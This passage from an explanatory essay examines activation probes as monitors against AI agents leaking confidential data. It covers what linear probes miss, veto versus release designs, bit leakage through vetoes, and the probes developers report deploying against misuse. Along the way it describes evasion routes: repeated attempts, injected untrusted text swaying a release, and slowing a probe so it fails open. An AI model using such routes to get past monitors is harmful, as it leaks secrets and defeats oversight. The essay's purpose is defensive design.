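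On a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, a million tool calls would produce about 55,000 second checks and 500 blocked calls. If only 100 of the million calls were leaks, at least 400 of the blocked calls would be harmless. A company could tolerate that, but the rates come from a different task. An email that leaks a price may be harder to distinguish from ordinary work than a request for help with a weapon.

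### What a silent probe can't rule out

Data can leave without triggering an alarm because the probe doesn't capture all the information in an activation. A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one weighted sum, and many different activations give the same sum. For example, if each activation has two numbers and the probe's weights are (1, 0), the activations (2, 3) and (2, −3) both score 2. The model's later layers can still use the second number to choose a different word or web page. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe ignores changes in 4,095 independent directions. A more complex probe can detect more, but the lack of an alarm still doesn't prove that the information is absent.

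A probe that could detect any trace of the bid price would have the opposite problem. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so some trace of the price nearly always remains after the model has read it. The probe would therefore raise an alarm on every later call, including the email to the café about lunch, and would be no more precise than a single label for the whole session.

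Activations also don't carry over between sessions or between models. Suppose the assistant saves notes about the bid on Monday and reads them in a new session on Thursday. The model computes Thursday's activations from Thursday's prompt, with no record of where the notes came from. If the assistant passes the notes to an agent that runs on another model, that agent gets only the text. In both cases, a label can stay with the notes if the software stores it beside them. The software could save the probe's alarm the same way, but the alarm would then be a label that software would have to track.

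Whether an email is a leak can change even when the model's prompt doesn't. Suppose an outside adviser leaves the deal on Thursday, and the company removes the adviser from the bid file's list of readers. A request on Friday to email the file to the adviser could give the model the same prompt, and therefore the same activations, as a request on Wednesday, when the email was still allowed. A label check can look up the current list before each call, but a probe can't detect the change unless someone puts it in the prompt.

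### Blocking calls and releasing them

A probe can still be useful alongside a label tracker, but its effect on the guarantee depends on which decisions it can change. The argument below is reasoned from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

| Arrangement | When a call runs | What remains of explicit secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone | The policy allows it | All of it |
| Probe can veto | The policy allows it and the probe raises no alarm | All of it |
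| Probe can release | The policy allows it or the probe raises no alarm | Only as much as the probe's miss rate supports |

Suppose first that the probe can only veto calls, so every call that runs has still passed the policy check. Costa and colleagues define explicit secrecy to cover unfinished runs as well as finished ones, so stopping a run early can't violate it. If the agent tries something else after a veto, the policy checks that call too. The proof doesn't depend on the model making sensible choices, so it still holds if a veto leads the agent to make a strange one.

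The probe computes its score from activations, which may depend on a secret. If the software notifies the agent of the veto, it must give that message the combined label of everything the probe's model had read. Labeling the message public would create the kind of flow the policy is meant to stop.

A veto can also reveal something to an outsider who notices that an expected email didn't arrive. If the probe vetoes emails more often when the price is above $50, a missing email is evidence about the price. Explicit secrecy permits this leak because it is an implicit flow, but the leak would break noninterference in a system that satisfied it before the probe was added. For example, an agent that sends the same public newsletter every Friday reveals nothing about the price until a probe starts blocking some issues.

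Each visible decision to allow or veto a call reveals at most one bit, so 15 planned calls can reveal up to 15 bits, enough to convey the bid price. If the software instead ends the session at the first veto, only 16 outcomes are possible (a stop at one of the 15 calls, or no stop), and they reveal at most four bits. That is a good reason to end the session, although false alarms then interrupt more work.

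Letting the probe release calls that the policy forbids can free harmless calls blocked because of label creep, but it can also let leaks through. If the policy blocks 10,000 calls and only 100 of them are leaks, a probe with a 5% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate would release 9,801 harmless calls and five leaks that the policy alone would have stopped.

An attacker could also keep trying until a leak got through, and the 5% figure applies only to leaks like those in the tests. When an agent has read a stranger's email, the stranger has written part of the text that produces the activations. Untrusted text can therefore influence the decision to release a secret, which robust declassification is supposed to prevent.

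A probe can help more harmless work get through without this risk if it is used only to choose which data to hide before the model runs again, as Siddiqui and colleagues do with perplexity. The policy would still check the new call.

### Getting the activations

A company that uses a closed model usually receives its text but not its activations. Chauhan and Revankar therefore left out their activation detector when they tested such models. A company without activations can ask the provider to run a probe, switch to an open model that it runs itself, or feed the transcript to a small open model and probe that model's activations.

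Dong and colleagues and Štorek and colleagues both found that small substitute models work well, but using one gives up the main compute saving of probes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe covering every layer of a model takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. A probe on a substitute is also effectively a text monitor, since it can use only what appears in the transcript. If the provider hides the original model's reasoning, the probe can't use it.

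Probes also need maintenance when the main model changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that activation patterns differ between models, so the company trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. Error rates measured on the old model no longer apply to the new one. A substitute that reads transcripts can stay the same, but its threshold still needs testing because the new model will produce different transcripts.

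Running a probe on live requests requires tracking which activations belong to which request. The software that serves a model saves time by processing tokens from many requests together, and the mix changes at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that does this tracking. A tracking mistake would make the probe score one employee's session using another's activations. By default, the library does not run when the serving software vLLM splits a model across several workers, which would rule out many large models.

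Khatri's library can run a probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe can stop a request, and the operator can set a time limit and choose whether the request continues (failing open) or stops (failing closed) if the probe is late. An asynchronous probe only observes, so it doesn't slow the model down, but by default it discards the oldest activations when its queue is full. It might then raise no alarm because it never received the relevant activation.

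Whether a probe should fail open or closed when it is late depends on its role. If it adds protection on top of a sound policy, the company loses only that extra protection when it fails open. A probe that can release calls should always fail closed, because otherwise an attacker could get a secret out by slowing the probe down.

Companies should treat stored activations as confidential, because they may expose much of what the agents have read, as the PIN experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues suggests. If a company labeled an archive of everyone's sessions with the people permitted to read all of them, that list could easily be empty.

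The archive would also be large. A model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation produces about 377 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, so a 10,000-token conversation would take up 3.8 gigabytes. Saving only the scores largely avoids both problems, but engineers can't train a new probe on old scores. Khatri's library logs the shape and number format of activations but not their contents, and by default it removes the prompt text from logs it sends to other systems.

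### What AI developers use these classifiers for

Most of the activation classifiers that AI developers described in 2026 detect people misusing a model, especially for weapons or cyberattacks. Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in July, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further safeguards that build on them. Reflection AI built a probe for its Beam model.

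| Developer | What the system detects | Reported accuracy | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to get past it | About 1/40 of an earlier system that ran a Claude Haiku classifier on everything |
| Google | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Similar to a monitor that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash | Less than 1/10,000 of a language-model monitor, or about 1/50 of Flash's cost when Flash checks the uncertain cases |
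| OpenAI | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse | The whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cyber cases in a difficult test | Some answers pause for a second check |
| Reflection AI | Cyber misuse | 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor using Kimi K3 | 0.6% less output per second with 64 users, plus one extra GPU |

These systems use little enough computation to run on every conversation. When OpenAI's classifiers find activations that suggest harmful text is coming, the software pauses the answer while another check examines it, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A company could handle a suspicious tool call in the same way.

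The evidence of resistance to attackers varies in strength. Anthropic's testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past its system and could change their methods as they went, which is a harder test than a fixed set of attacks. Reflection AI replayed attacks that Gray Swan had adapted to Beam and estimated that the probe would reduce their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacks were recorded, so nobody could adapt them to the probe.

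Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's complete set of safeguards, with more information than real attackers would have. In every round before launch, the institute found universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many forbidden cyber requests. Developing one often took only hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it learned about, but the institute expects to find similar ones.

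None of the classifiers in the table detects a company's confidential data. Anthropic's injection probes come closer, since they detect one cause of leaks. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that Opus 5's own resistance, injection probes and auto mode together reduce the success rate of injection attacks to "~0". That figure covers all three defenses, so it doesn't show how much the probes contribute. Calculating an upper limit on the success rate would also require the number of independent attempts.
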